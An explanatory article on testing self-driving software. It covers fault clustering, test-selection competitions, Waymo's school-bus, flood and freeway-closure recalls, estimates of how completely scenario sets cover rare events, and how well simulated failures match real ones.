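A list of failed runs doesn't show how many faults the software has. For example, SafePlanner's 520 failures had only 15 causes. Counting runs can also make an update look better than it is. Suppose the old version fails 40 stored scenarios, and an update fixes a fault that caused 30 of those failures but adds a new fault that causes 3 others. The total falls by about two-thirds, to 13, even though the update introduced a fault.

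Testers separate the faults by describing each failed run with features such as what the car hit, the side of the impact, the car's speed and the manoeuvre it was attempting. A clustering program groups runs with similar descriptions, and an engineer studies one or two from each group. Each group should count as one fault, but the tester should keep all its scenarios, because the harm from a fault depends on every situation where it occurs.

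Failures that look alike may have different causes. In SafePlanner's tests, one car stood still because an imaginary wall remained at a stop sign, but a car that stopped because it had lost its route would look much the same. One cause can also produce a rear-end crash in one run and a sideswipe in another. The best way to check whether a group of failures shares a cause is to fix the suspected cause and rerun the whole group. If a run still fails, either the failure has another cause or the fix is incomplete.

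### What the tool competitions found

*ICST Tool Competition 2025* (Birchler, Klikovits and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest that compared five selection tools on 32,580 lane-keeping tests with known results, divided into 36 suites. The tools could learn from 80% of each suite and had to choose tests from the rest. The baseline selected each test with 50% probability. The table shows averages over the suites.

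| Tool | Tests selected | Share of selected tests that failed | Simulation time per failure, compared with random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 88 | 38% | 100% |
| DETOUR | 68 | 47% | 80% |
| CertiFail | 48 | 52% | 83% |
| Graph Selector | 72 | 54% | 74% |
| DRVN Tool | 14 | 74% | 47% |
| ITS4SDC | 68 | 80% | 42% |

ITS4SDC did best on both measures of efficiency. Every tool took less than 16 seconds on average to select scenarios, which is negligible compared with the simulation time it could save.

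Neither measure counts the failures a tool missed, so a tool that selected only one test that was certain to fail would score 100% in the third column. Estimating roughly from the averages, a typical suite had about 180 tests, of which nearly 70 failed. ITS4SDC selected about 55 of those failing tests, and the DRVN Tool selected about 10. The DRVN Tool would therefore have missed most of the failures, even though its score of 74% was close to ITS4SDC's 80%.

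The contest also counted every failing test as a separate fault, so 55 tight bends that the car took too fast would count as 55 faults. The roads each tool selected were about equally diverse in shape. Because each suite used the same driving program and settings throughout, the results don't show how well any tool would work on a new software version.

A tight bend is harder after a long straight, where the car has had time to speed up. This is one reason to treat the road as a sequence, as *An LSTM-based Test Selection Method for Self-Driving Cars* (2025) does with a neural network designed for sequences.

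The 2026 contests moved from selecting tests to ordering them. *ICST Tool Competition 2026* (Aryan, Starace and colleagues, 2026) describes the contest at the software testing conference ICST. Organisers ranked entrants separately at SBFT, a workshop on search-based testing and fuzzing. Gullu, Shah and Pfahl (2026), in *ITEP4SDC at the SBFT 2026 Tool Competition*, estimate each road's chance of failure from its curvature, angles and length, and put the most likely failures first. This is the first ranking in the five-scenario example, which ignores severity and exposure. *SBFT Tool Competition 2026* (Aryan, Fulcini and colleagues, 2026) compared one tool with a random order, which can show whether the tool does better than random ordering but not which approach to ordering is best.

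Roads for lane-keeping tests are convenient because a computer can generate thousands of them and the failure criterion is clear. But they contain no other traffic, and an update to a robotaxi can cause failures unrelated to the shape of the road.

### How an update sent Waymo's cars past school buses

In most of the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, and wait until the bus has finished loading. In late 2025, Waymo's cars sometimes stopped but drove on too early. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), explains how a software update caused this.

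Waymo designed its cars to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. If the software calculated that a car might be blocking one, the car would move on. The release of 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After that, the software would sometimes treat a car waiting for a school bus as blocking it, and the car would drive past the bus. The features for avoiding priority vehicles had not caused this problem before the release.

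Waymo dates the first known case to 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then continued while the stop arm was still out. On the same day in Atlanta, a Waymo car stopped at a side street beside a school bus, then drove around its front near children getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation into the Atlanta incident on 17 October, after media reports (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, NHTSA, 2025).

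Waymo's engineers found the cause in October while analysing a rise in the number of cars passing school buses. On 30 October, a company safety committee decided to release a hotfix, an urgent correction outside the normal schedule. The hotfix prioritised staying stopped for a loading bus over getting out of another vehicle's way. Waymo installed it between 5 and 17 November and formally recalled 3,067 vehicles on 10 December.

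Waymo reported 12 traffic citations related to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November, and no collisions. The fleet was driving about 2 million miles a week, so it received roughly one citation per 1.2 million miles.

The incidents continued after Waymo said it had updated the software. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that the Austin school district had told NHTSA of five more in November. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the National Transportation Safety Board, describes a case from 12 January 2026. The car stopped correctly for a bus in Austin and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles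 also passed the bus. The car illegally passed a school bus, as in the recalled fault, but the immediate cause was a person's wrong answer.

NHTSA has since opened a recall query into 2,895 vehicles to examine whether the recall fixed the problem. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. The Austin district had documented 19 violations and Atlanta's schools six. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports that NHTSA's filing, RQ26006, lists 6 November as the opening date and that NHTSA kept the total number of incidents confidential. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March.

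The fix may have lowered the incident rate even though most incidents came after it, because the faulty software was in wide use for about two months and the period since has been much longer. If there were 12 incidents in the first two months and 13 in the next four, the rate would have nearly halved. Judging the fix requires knowing how many times the cars met a stopped school bus before and after it. In a letter to Waymo dated 3 December 2025, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA requested encounter counts for each vehicle.

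### Choosing regression tests after an update

Waymo does not say in its recall report which simulations it ran before the August release, and for the hotfix it mentions only "successful validation". Waymo may not have had the school-bus test in its scenario library, may have had it but did not select it, or may have run it and seen the software pass. NHTSA asked Waymo to describe all related tests and simulations and supply the documents.

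The fault was in how two parts of the software worked together. Waymo changed the prediction method, and the failure appeared in a rule about giving way to buses. A tester who reran the bus scenarios only when someone changed the bus rules would have skipped them after this change. Rerunning every scenario that depends on prediction would rule out few scenarios, because nearly all of them depend on it.

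Testers can use less computation by feeding stored recordings to the old and new software and comparing their decisions. If, for example, the old version determines that the car is not blocking a bus and the new version determines that it is, the tester runs that scenario in full. The tester doesn't have to guess what the update might break, but this method can miss differences that appear only after the car leaves its recorded path. Differential stress testing can then search for other situations in which only the new version fails.

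The scenario also has to last long enough. The fault appeared while the car was waiting, so a test that ended when the car first stopped would have recorded a pass. Long waits take a long time to simulate, which is why the bus scenario ranked last in the five-scenario example when the tester divided expected harm by running time. A simulator can shorten the wait by having the children board quickly, but then the wait may be too short for the car to classify itself as an obstruction.

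Past results would also have been a poor guide. If the older software had reliably waited for school buses, a classifier trained on its runs would have rated the scenario as safe, and testers ranking scenarios by chance of failure would have put it near the bottom. To avoid missing such cases, testers can run at least one scenario of every type on each release, whatever its rank. With 500 types, that would take 500 of the 18,000 nightly runs, or less than 3%. For duties as clear and important as stopping for a school bus, several versions of the scenario should be compulsory.

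Tests of a fix should check that the car waits when the stop arm is out, and that it moves out of the way of a bus that has finished loading and needs to pull out. A fix that kept the car still near every bus would pass the first test and fail the second. A test of the car's software alone would leave out what happened in the January incident, when the car asked for help and got the wrong answer. To cover this case, the tester can make the assistant's reply a parameter of the scenario, set to "yes", "no" or no reply, and check whether the car still waits when its cameras can see the stop arm.

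## How much of the open world a scenario set covers

A car could pass all 200,000 scenarios in a developer's library and still meet a situation on its first day on the road that none of them contained. Coverage is the share of a defined space of situations that the tests have exercised, which testers can calculate from their records. They can only estimate completeness, which is how much of what happens on real roads is included in that space.

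### Full coverage of an incomplete definition

Testers can measure coverage by parameter ranges, road types or operating conditions. An operational design domain with four road types, four kinds of weather, and both day and night has 32 combinations, so a test set that includes 24 of them covers 75%.

A test set can reach 100% coverage and still leave out a hazard, because the calculation includes only the parameters people have defined. Shekar and Arab's figure of 100%, for example, is an average over the five parameters they chose. If they added the depth of water on the road as a sixth parameter with five bins, and every run so far had used a dry road, the tests would cover only one of the five bins. The average would drop to (5 + 0.2)/6, or about 87%, even though the tests hadn't changed.

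The same problem affects comparisons between test sets. Shekar and Arab report 68% coverage for scenarios that experts wrote by hand and 100% for those their language model wrote. The model's scenarios filled the five ranges more completely, but the percentages don't show whether they included more kinds of danger.

Testers can also weight each combination by its exposure, meaning its share of the miles driven within the definition. The 24 tested combinations might then cover 99% of driving. The other 1% might be snowy nights on country roads, where a large share of the serious failures could occur.

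Hazard analysis has a similar limit. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) argues that industry standards focus on reducing risk from specifically identified hazards and assume that a human is supervising the vehicle. A human driver can deal with a hazard that nobody listed, but a car without a driver has to handle it on its own.

### Have the recordings included every type?

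The coupon collector's problem offers one way to estimate how complete a scenario set is. Suppose every cereal packet contains one of 100 equally common cards. Completing the set takes 519 packets on average, and the last card takes 100 of those, because each packet has only a 1% chance of containing it. For driving, the cards represent scenario types and the packets represent recorded scenarios.

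Some scenario types are rarer than others, and the rarest largely determine how many recordings a tester needs. A tester needs about 30,000 recorded scenarios for a 95% chance of capturing a 1-in-10,000 type at least once, according to the formula for failure-free miles.

In *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025), Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues applied this reasoning to drone recordings of German motorways. They trained a neural network to sort 9,841 three-second scenarios into categories by the positions and speeds of up to nine vehicles. They then added a hypothetical undiscovered category and simulated random draws until every category had appeared. The table shows how many scenarios they needed to be 95% confident of having seen every category.

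| Frequency of the undiscovered category | 64 known categories | 128 known categories | 253 known categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,853 | 29,986 | 35,773 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,544 | 35,549 | 39,144 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 296,881 | 301,999 | 296,292 |

The 9,841 recordings are more than enough to find a 1-in-1,000 type when sorted into 64 categories, but only a third of what the tester needs when sorted into 128. This is probably because the finer sorting left at least one category with a single recording. Such a category has an estimated frequency of about 1 in 10,000, so finding it again takes about 30,000 recordings. Roßberg and colleagues found no reliable way to choose the number of categories.

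The calculation also allows for only one undiscovered type. If there were 1,000 undiscovered types, each with a frequency of 1 in 10,000, then 30,000 recordings would miss about 50 of them. Finding them all with 95% confidence would take about 99,000 recordings. Nobody knows how many undiscovered types there are, so a data set that passes this test may still be far from complete.

The categories have problems too. Roßberg and colleagues selected their data so that about two-thirds of the scenarios led to lane changes, which makes the category frequencies different from those in real traffic. Their network also assigns every scenario to the most similar known category. If several cars braked for a cow, the network would receive only the cars' movements and probably classify the scenario as ordinary braking. Similarly, Roßberg and colleagues note that an older method, in which experts define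 tags to describe each recording, can't detect a scenario that the tags don't cover.

### The chance that the next event is new

The Good–Turing estimate doesn't require the tester to know how many types exist. I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed it while working on the German Enigma cipher during the Second World War, as *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) recounts. *Cardinality Estimation Meets Good-Turing* (2015) gives the formula:

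chance that the next observation is a new type ≈ N₁/n,

where n is the number of observations and N₁ is the number of types that have occurred exactly once.

Suppose a developer has logged 10,000 unusual events and sorted them into types, 150 of which occurred only once. The next unusual event then has about a 150/10,000, or 1.5%, chance of being a new type. The reason is clearer if the log is shuffled. The last event in the shuffled log is a new type only if no other event shares its type, which is true of 150 events in 10,000. The next real event has almost the same chance of being new, since it follows 10,000 events instead of 9,999.

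If the cars log an unusual event every 1,000 miles, they will encounter a new type about every 67,000 miles. A fleet driving two million miles a week would at first find about 30 new types a week.

The 1.5% is the total probability for all unseen types, which *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* distinguishes from the probability of any particular one. If the log of 10,000 events contains no sinkholes, a tester can rule out only sinkhole frequencies above 3 in 10,000, at 95% confidence. The same limit applies to every other unseen type, so the 1.5% is probably spread over dozens of them. It also doesn't measure how dangerous they are, since the next new event might be a sinkhole or just a pedestrian in an unusual costume.

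A type of event that has occurred once or twice may still be too rare for developers to have tested it properly. The chance that the next event belongs to a type seen exactly k times is about (k + 1)Nₖ₊₁/n, where n is the number of events in the log and Nₖ₊₁ is the number of types seen k + 1 times. Suppose that in a log of 10,000 events, 150 types occurred once, 60 occurred twice and 35 occurred three times. The next event then has a 1.5% chance of being a new type, a 1.2% chance of belonging to a type seen once and a 1.05% chance of belonging to one seen twice. In total, 3.75% of future events would be of types with fewer than three examples. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) uses a similar threshold to estimate how often a machine-learning system will face conditions for which it has too little data, and to help decide when it should decline to answer.

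### When the estimate stops applying

The Good–Turing estimate assumes that events are independent and that the environment producing them stays the same. Moving to a new city breaks the second assumption. A log from Phoenix can be used to estimate how often new events will occur in Phoenix, but not in Pittsburgh. Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* lists local customs that a car has to understand, including putting out chairs to reserve parking spaces and the "Pittsburgh left", in which a driver turns left ahead of oncoming traffic as the light turns green.

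The world can also change while the fleet stays in the same area. Pedestrians might learn that robotaxis always give way and start stepping out in front of them. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Koopman warns that every change in the surroundings could make past experience invalid, just as a software update can. An update that lets cars use freeways for the first time exposes them to situations that the old log couldn't contain.

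Events from one fleet are often not independent either. If seven cars drive through the same unusual roadworks on one night, the log contains seven examples of that type, so the type doesn't count toward N₁ even though the developer has encountered it at only one place and time. The estimate will then be too low. Counting each site once per night would reduce the error.

The chance of seeing a new type of event also depends on how finely the tester sorts events. It is 100% if every event is its own type, and zero if they are all "unusual events". A sensible rule is to put two events in different types when the car should respond to them differently. A cow and a horse standing in the road could share a type, but a horse with a rider needs its own.

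Missing log entries are harder to correct. A car that doesn't recognise a lane closure won't label it as one, so the developer may learn of it only from a complaint or a video. Testers can check the estimate by using the log up to September to predict what share of October's events will be of new types. If they predicted 1.5% and found 4%, they shouldn't rely on the estimate for November. This check won't reveal events that the cars never log.

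### Koopman's heavy-tail argument

A distribution has a heavy tail when it includes a huge number of events that are each rare but common in total. *Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018) uses two imaginary worlds to show what this could mean for testing. In both, a car encounters an unsafe surprise once every million miles. The developer tests for a billion miles, finds about 1,000 surprises and fixes every kind it has found.

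| | World with few kinds | World with many kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of surprise | 100 | 100,000 |
| Average distance between surprises of one kind | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
| Kinds found in a billion miles | All, about ten times each | About 1% |
| Average distance between surprises after the fixes | Almost none left | 1.01 million miles |

In the second world, the developer makes about ten times as many fixes as in the first, and the car is barely safer.

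Real roads might mix the two. Suppose half of all surprises come from 50 common kinds and half from 50,000 rare ones, with the same frequencies as in the table. The first billion miles of testing and fixing would double the distance between surprises to about 2.02 million miles, but the second billion would add only about 20,000 miles. Rapid early improvement is therefore weak evidence that it will continue.

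Koopman's numbers are illustrative, and one of the slides has a question mark after "heavy tail distribution". *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (2025) found that a power law, which has a heavy tail, fits recordings of human and automated driving from several continents, including rare dangerous behaviour. But a heavy tail in driving behaviour doesn't show how many kinds of surprise there are.

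A developer can use the Good–Turing estimate to tell which of Koopman's two worlds it is in long before its vehicles have driven a billion miles. In the first world, about 37 of the first 100 surprises would be the only one of their kind, compared with nearly all 100 in the second. If the share of one-off surprises stays high as the log grows, fixing them one at a time won't be enough.

The calculation also assumes that every fix works. Koopman warns in the later essay that training a system on a failure may not correct it, citing the attempts to teach Waymo's cars to stop for school buses. Passing the old tests is limited evidence too. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) describe the "pesticide paradox", in which software debugged until it passes a set of tests is free only of the faults those tests can find.

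### Why a complete list may not be necessary

In Koopman's two worlds, all surprises are equally serious, but a car that stops at the kerb because an inflatable Santa has confused it delays its passengers by only a few minutes. If most surprises end like that, developers can concentrate on the ones that could kill someone. Koopman agrees that risk matters more than frequency, and that the aim was always to catch enough cases to make the remaining risk acceptable, not to catch every one. Koopman thinks robotaxis have not reached that point and could easily take another decade to do so, if they can at all.

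The calculation also assumes that each fix solves only one kind of surprise. In the world with 100,000 kinds, suppose each of the 1,000 or so fixes also worked for 50 similar kinds that testing hadn't found, with no overlap between fixes. The fixes would remove about half of all surprises instead of 1%. It's plausible that fixes for objects carry over to similar objects, since a car that learns to stop for a cow will probably also stop for a horse.

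Generalising is harder when familiar things appear in a new combination. In one of Koopman's examples, a pedestrian rests a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign, and the car should stop, let the pedestrian cross if they want to, and then drive on. In another, a construction worker holds a stop sign on a pole, and the car should wait until the worker turns the sign round. A test set could cover the person, the pole and the sign individually without testing whether the car can tell the two situations apart.

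Developers can measure generalisation by withholding some kinds of surprise from the engineers. If they collect 200 kinds, use 160 for development and then find that the car handles 30 of the other 40, its success rate on unfamiliar kinds is 75%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 60% to 86%. Coverage can't provide this estimate, which applies only to surprises like those in the collection. The 40 kinds can be used this way only once, because engineers will fix the failures they reveal.

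A car can also respond safely without knowing what it has encountered. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman argues that a car needs some way to detect that it is facing a surprise. It can then slow down, stop or ask a remote assistant. Koopman's later essay sets out what remote help requires:

1. The car has to know that it needs help, although machine-learning systems tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations.
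2. The assistant has to understand the situation, including anything important that happened before the call.
3. The assistant needs enough time and control to resolve it.
4. The assistant has to make the right decision, because the car often can't detect a wrong one.

If each step worked 95% of the time, independently of the others, the whole process would work only 81% of the time. Stopping to wait may also be unsafe, especially in a freeway lane.

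Even so, this reply to the heavy-tail argument is largely right. Developers can't list everything that might happen, so they need direct evidence of how the car behaves when something unlisted happens. They can get some of that evidence by testing the fallback, for example by hiding the cause of a blocked road and checking whether the car stops in a safe place and asks for help.

### How a large fleet meets rare events

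A person who drives 12,000 miles a year would take more than 800 years, on average, to encounter a situation that occurs once in ten million miles. In October 2025, NHTSA put Waymo's driving at about two million miles a week. At that rate, the fleet would encounter the situation every five weeks on average. By the spring of 2026, the fleet was driving nearly twice as far a week, which reduces the interval to less than three weeks.

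At two million miles a week, there is a 37% chance that the situation won't occur for five weeks, and a 5% chance that it won't occur for 15 weeks. A month without it after a software fix is therefore weak evidence that the fix worked.

NHTSA used similar reasoning when it opened its school-bus investigation. The agency judged from the fleet's mileage and from discussions with Waymo that other incidents had probably already happened. A large fleet encounters rare problems sooner, and a developer can send a correction to every car. But the cars also share their faults, so thousands of them will repeat a mistake that one human driver might make whenever the same conditions arise.

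### The flooded road

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed, the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going. Four days later, Waymo decided to recall 3,791 vehicles. The filing describes the defect as slowing but not stopping for such water on higher-speed roads, and does not give a cause.

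Flooding was already a familiar hazard, and two months earlier Waymo had published a flooded street generated by its world model. The example shows that Waymo could simulate a flood, but it doesn't show which floods Waymo used in tests or how its software performed in them.

The car failed when it met deep water on a faster road and continued slowly. A tester who listed "flood" as one weather condition could mark it as covered after a single test on a 25 mph street. If the test required only that the car detect the water and slow down, the drive on 20 April would have passed. A better set of tests would vary the water's depth and the speed limit, and require the car to stop when the water is too deep but continue through a shallow puddle.

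Waymo's interim remedy was to narrow the operational design domain. On the day of the incident, it used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. NHTSA noted in its acknowledgement of the recall that the final remedy was still under development. Avoiding floods is a sensible temporary measure if Waymo can predict them, but weather doesn't predict every flood, since a burst water main can flood a road on a dry day.

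### The closed freeway lanes

Waymo's cars repeatedly drove into closed parts of freeways during 2026, although roadworks are at least as familiar as floods. The April and May incidents in this table come from another Waymo filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The later ones come from *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

| Dates in 2026 | Incidents | What happened |
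|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | 6 | Cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones |
| 18 May | 7 | Cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction |
| 1 October to 6 November | 8 | Cars were involved in closed-lane incidents on freeways |
| 9 November | 3 | Cars were involved in further closed-lane incidents |

Waymo said the May incidents may have happened because its software failed to recognise the construction zone, wrongly gave priority to avoiding another hazard on the freeway, or both. DoNews' *世界模型在自动驾驶应用，为什么卡在施工道路？* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the recall, points out that these are different faults, one in perception and the other in ranking risks, with the same visible result.

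The two faults need different tests. A tester can check perception by varying the signs, lighting and cone spacing on an otherwise empty freeway. Testing how the car ranks risks requires a second hazard at the same time, such as a lorry drifting toward the car while the cones block the lane on its other side. A covering array would include such pairs only if the tester had made the second hazard a parameter.

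Waymo restricted freeway driving after the May incidents and recalled 3,871 vehicles to update their software. The update was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority and slow the car when it might already be in one. Waymo also changed its operations so that remote assistants could do more if a car entered a zone. It began returning to freeways on 25 June, and all the affected vehicles had the update by 29 June.

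Some cars still entered closed lanes in the autumn, after these changes. It is unclear from these incidents whether the changes helped, because the cars may have driven past many more closures in the autumn than in the spring. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the 11 incidents. After California barred its driverless cars from freeways in November, Waymo stopped freeway trips nationwide. *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis After They Drove Into Closed Freeway Lanes* (Chen, 2026) reported a second recall on 21 November, and Rivers puts it at 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole fleet.

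For now, the remedy for the second recall is to keep the cars off freeways. This removes the immediate danger but also shrinks the operational design domain. A scenario set with no freeway closures could now cover the whole domain, even though the cars may be no better at handling those closures. Before Waymo returns to freeways, its testers would have to put freeway closures back into the domain's definition and measure coverage again.

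## Whether simulated failures match real ones

Waymo's testers can simulate thousands of freeway closures before the cars return to freeways, but the results are useful only if the simulated car makes the same mistakes as the real one. The sim-to-real gap is the difference between how a system behaves in simulation and in the physical world. It can cause false failures, which happen only in the simulator, or hide real ones.

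Failures that occur only in simulation waste engineers' time, but engineers usually recognise them eventually because they investigate failures. They rarely investigate passes, so a real failure that the simulation misses can go unnoticed until the car or robot is used in public.

### Four sources of the gap

| Source | False failure | Hidden failure |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor appearance | A simulated pedestrian looks artificial, and the camera software misses them | The simulated lens is always clean, so the software detects a pedestrian whom dirt would have hidden |
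| Physics and contact | A mug is too slippery, and the robot drops it | Tyres grip a wet road too well, and the car stops in time |
| Behaviour of other actors | A replayed car doesn't brake and hits the tested car from behind | Simulated drivers always give way, so a reckless merge causes no crash |
| Timing | An overloaded computer delivers the braking command late | The simulator pauses while the system calculates, so a slow system never reacts late |

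Small errors in a simulator's physics can change the result of a test. Suppose a car travelling at 20 m/s brakes for an obstacle 35 metres away on a wet road. If the simulator uses a friction coefficient μ of 0.7, the car stops in v²/(2μg), or 29 metres. If the real coefficient is 0.5, the car needs 41 metres and hits the obstacle at about 7.5 m/s.

Pausing the simulator while the planning program computes makes results easier to repeat, but it hides delays. A program that takes 0.3 seconds to respond instead of 0.1 would do equally well in such a simulator, but on a real road at 15 m/s, the car would travel another 3 metres before responding.

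A simulator's errors can also cancel out. If it makes pedestrians too easy to detect and the brakes too weak, its crash rate might match the real one by chance. A software update to the vehicle that improved pedestrian detection would then prevent crashes on the road but hardly any in the simulator.

Testers can look for the source of a mismatch by replacing simulated parts with real ones, one at a time. For example, Feng and colleagues' track tests used real tyres and brakes but simulated traffic.

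### From the simulator to the test track

The most direct check is to run the same scenarios in simulation and in the real world. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) did this in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, using a Lincoln car running Apollo at a test site in California. They built a detailed simulated copy of the site and used Scenic to describe one scenario, in which the car turns right while a pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates and then continues. Its three parameters were when the pedestrian set off, how far they walked before hesitating, and how long they hesitated.

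A run counted as unsafe if the car's centre came within 2.5 metres of the pedestrian's centre. The front bumper is 2.1 metres from the car's centre, so this limit was only 0.4 metres beyond the bumper. About 2% of 1,294 simulated runs were unsafe. The researchers chose seven cases to repeat on the track, where a motor pulled a pedestrian dummy across the road.

| Result in simulation | Cases | Track runs | Unsafe track runs |
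|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, but close to unsafe cases | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Safe, with only safe cases nearby | 2 | 5 | 0 |

Cases that failed in simulation also failed in 62.5% of their track runs, and cases that passed in simulation also passed in 93.3% of theirs. If the simulator's results had no connection with the track's, a split at least this uneven would occur about 1% of the time. That calculation generously assumes that the 23 runs were independent, although they came from only seven cases. The 62.5% is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 24% to 91%.

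In one run, the car braked, crept forward while the dummy hesitated, and hit it. Apollo had failed to detect the dummy for at least a second. In another run of the same case, the car came too close because its planner kept switching between giving way and going first. Both runs count as matching the simulation because the measure is distance, although their causes differed. A developer who fixed the cause of the simulated failure might therefore fix only one of them.

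The distances themselves often differed widely. In one case, the closest distance was 5.85 metres in simulation but 1.94 metres in one track run. In another, it ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres over five track runs. The car kept a greater distance on the track than in simulation in 17 of the 23 runs, so simulation usually made this scenario look more dangerous than it was on the track.

Some of the mismatch came from the track equipment. The motor could not start automatically when the car reached a set point, so someone watched a countdown and started it by hand. Fremont and colleagues also list GPS errors in the starting position, sparser lidar data in simulation and differences between the computers running Apollo. The simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator didn't properly account for a slight uphill slope.

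### How many passes would fail on the track

Fremont and colleagues' results give more reason to trust simulated failures than simulated passes. About 26 of their 1,294 simulated runs were unsafe, and if 62.5% of those were also unsafe on the track, that would be about 16 real failures. The other 1,268 runs were safe in simulation, but if only 2% of them were unsafe on the track, they would include about 25 real failures, more than the 16 among the simulated failures.

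The track tests can't rule this out. Five safe runs out of five show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below 45%, and those five runs came from just two cases. Showing that fewer than 1% of simulated passes fail on the track would take about 300 runs without a failure.

Fremont and colleagues needed about eight people for half a day to set up the track and another half-day for around 25 runs. At that pace, 300 runs of one scenario would take the team six and a half days, or 52 person-days. Track tests are therefore useful for checking a simulator but too slow to replace it. Testers should still spend some of their track time on randomly chosen scenarios that passed in simulation, because repeating only the simulated failures would not reveal failures that the simulator missed.

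### When the same simulation gives different results

Fremont and colleagues also simulated four track runs, using the pedestrian's actual timing from each. They ran each simulation five times. Ideally, all five would have reproduced the track run exactly.

Fremont and colleagues compared the car's simulated and real paths using the Skorokhod metric, which measures the largest mismatch between two paths in position or timing. A path that is 1 metre off at a single point scores 1, and so does one that is correct but a second late throughout. The simulated paths differed from those on the track by 5 to 11 on average, and from each other by 1.1 to 3.7. If the difference between simulation and track were small enough, testers could transfer a guarantee from simulation to reality, but Fremont and colleagues conclude that their simulator was not accurate enough for that.

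The simulator always gave the same output for the same input, so the variation between identical runs came from Apollo or from the timing of messages between the two programs. A test is flaky if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails when nothing has changed. Flakiness may come from the test equipment, but it can also show that the driving system is unstable, for example because a delay of a few milliseconds decides whether it yields. Feeding the system the same recorded sensor data several times helps to separate these causes, because if its decisions still vary, the simulated traffic isn't the cause.

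Rerunning flaky tests filters out false failures, but it can also hide real faults that appear only intermittently. Suppose a fault in the simulator spoils 1% of runs. A night of 18,000 runs then produces about 180 false failures. Almost all of these disappear if the tester reports a failure only when it recurs in both of two reruns. But a real fault that appears in 30% of runs would recur in both reruns only 9% of the time. Recording how often each scenario fails is better than labelling it pass or fail.

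### Requiring two simulators to agree

Rerunning a scenario in the same simulator can't reveal an error the simulator makes every time, such as giving tyres too much grip. A second simulator built by a different team might not make the same error, so a tester could choose to trust only failures that occur in both.

Suppose a self-driving vehicle would fail in 100 of 1,000 scenarios on a real road. Each of two simulators detects 80% of these failures but also reports false failures in 10% of the other 900 scenarios. The table shows the tester's results if the two simulators' errors are independent.

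| Rule for reporting a failure | Real failures reported | False failures reported | Real failures missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One simulator fails | 80 | 90 | 20 |
| Both fail | 64 | 9 | 36 |
| Either fails | 96 | 171 | 4 |

Counting a failure only when both simulators produce it raises the share of reported failures that are real from 47% to 88%, but nearly doubles the number of real failures missed. The rule is good for choosing which failures to repeat on a track, where each run is expensive. When deciding whether a release is safe, a failure in either simulator is a reason to look more closely, so requiring both is a poor rule.

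Two simulators' errors are unlikely to be fully independent. Both may use the same tyre formula or traffic recordings, so they can agree on a wrong result. The scenario may also change when the tester moves it from one simulator to the other. ASAM warns that even a standard scenario file can give different results on different simulators, so a disagreement might come from how the scenario was converted rather than from the physics.

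### Right ranking, wrong success rate

Simulation can correctly show robot developers which version of a policy is best but mislead them about whether that version is good enough to use.

Suppose fetching a mug involves six contacts with objects, and each contact has a 5% chance of failing because of a simulator error, such as the mug slipping when it shouldn't. A run then has a 0.95⁶, or 74%, chance of avoiding these errors. The table shows four imaginary policies. Policy D puts objects down and grips them again, which doubles its contacts.

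| Policy | Contacts per run | Real success rate | Simulated success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 90% | 66% |
| B | 6 | 70% | 51% |
| C | 6 | 50% | 37% |
| D | 12 | 90% | 49% |

The simulator ranks A, B and C in the right order, but a developer who required 80% before release would wrongly reject A. The simulator also ranks D below B, although D is much better in reality. Rankings are therefore most reliable for policies that work in similar ways, such as successive versions of one neural network.

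Researchers use two measures to compare simulated and real success rates. The Pearson correlation is 1 if the points lie on a rising straight line, so policies A, B and C together score 1 even though all three simulated rates are wrong. The mean maximum rank violation measures errors in how the simulator ranks the policies, and is 0 if there are none. For each policy, it takes the largest difference in real success rate between that policy and any other that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to it, and averages these differences over all policies. The simulator ranks B and D in the wrong order, and their real rates differ by 0.20, while A and C have no violation, so the result is (0.20 + 0.20 + 0 + 0)/4, or 0.10.

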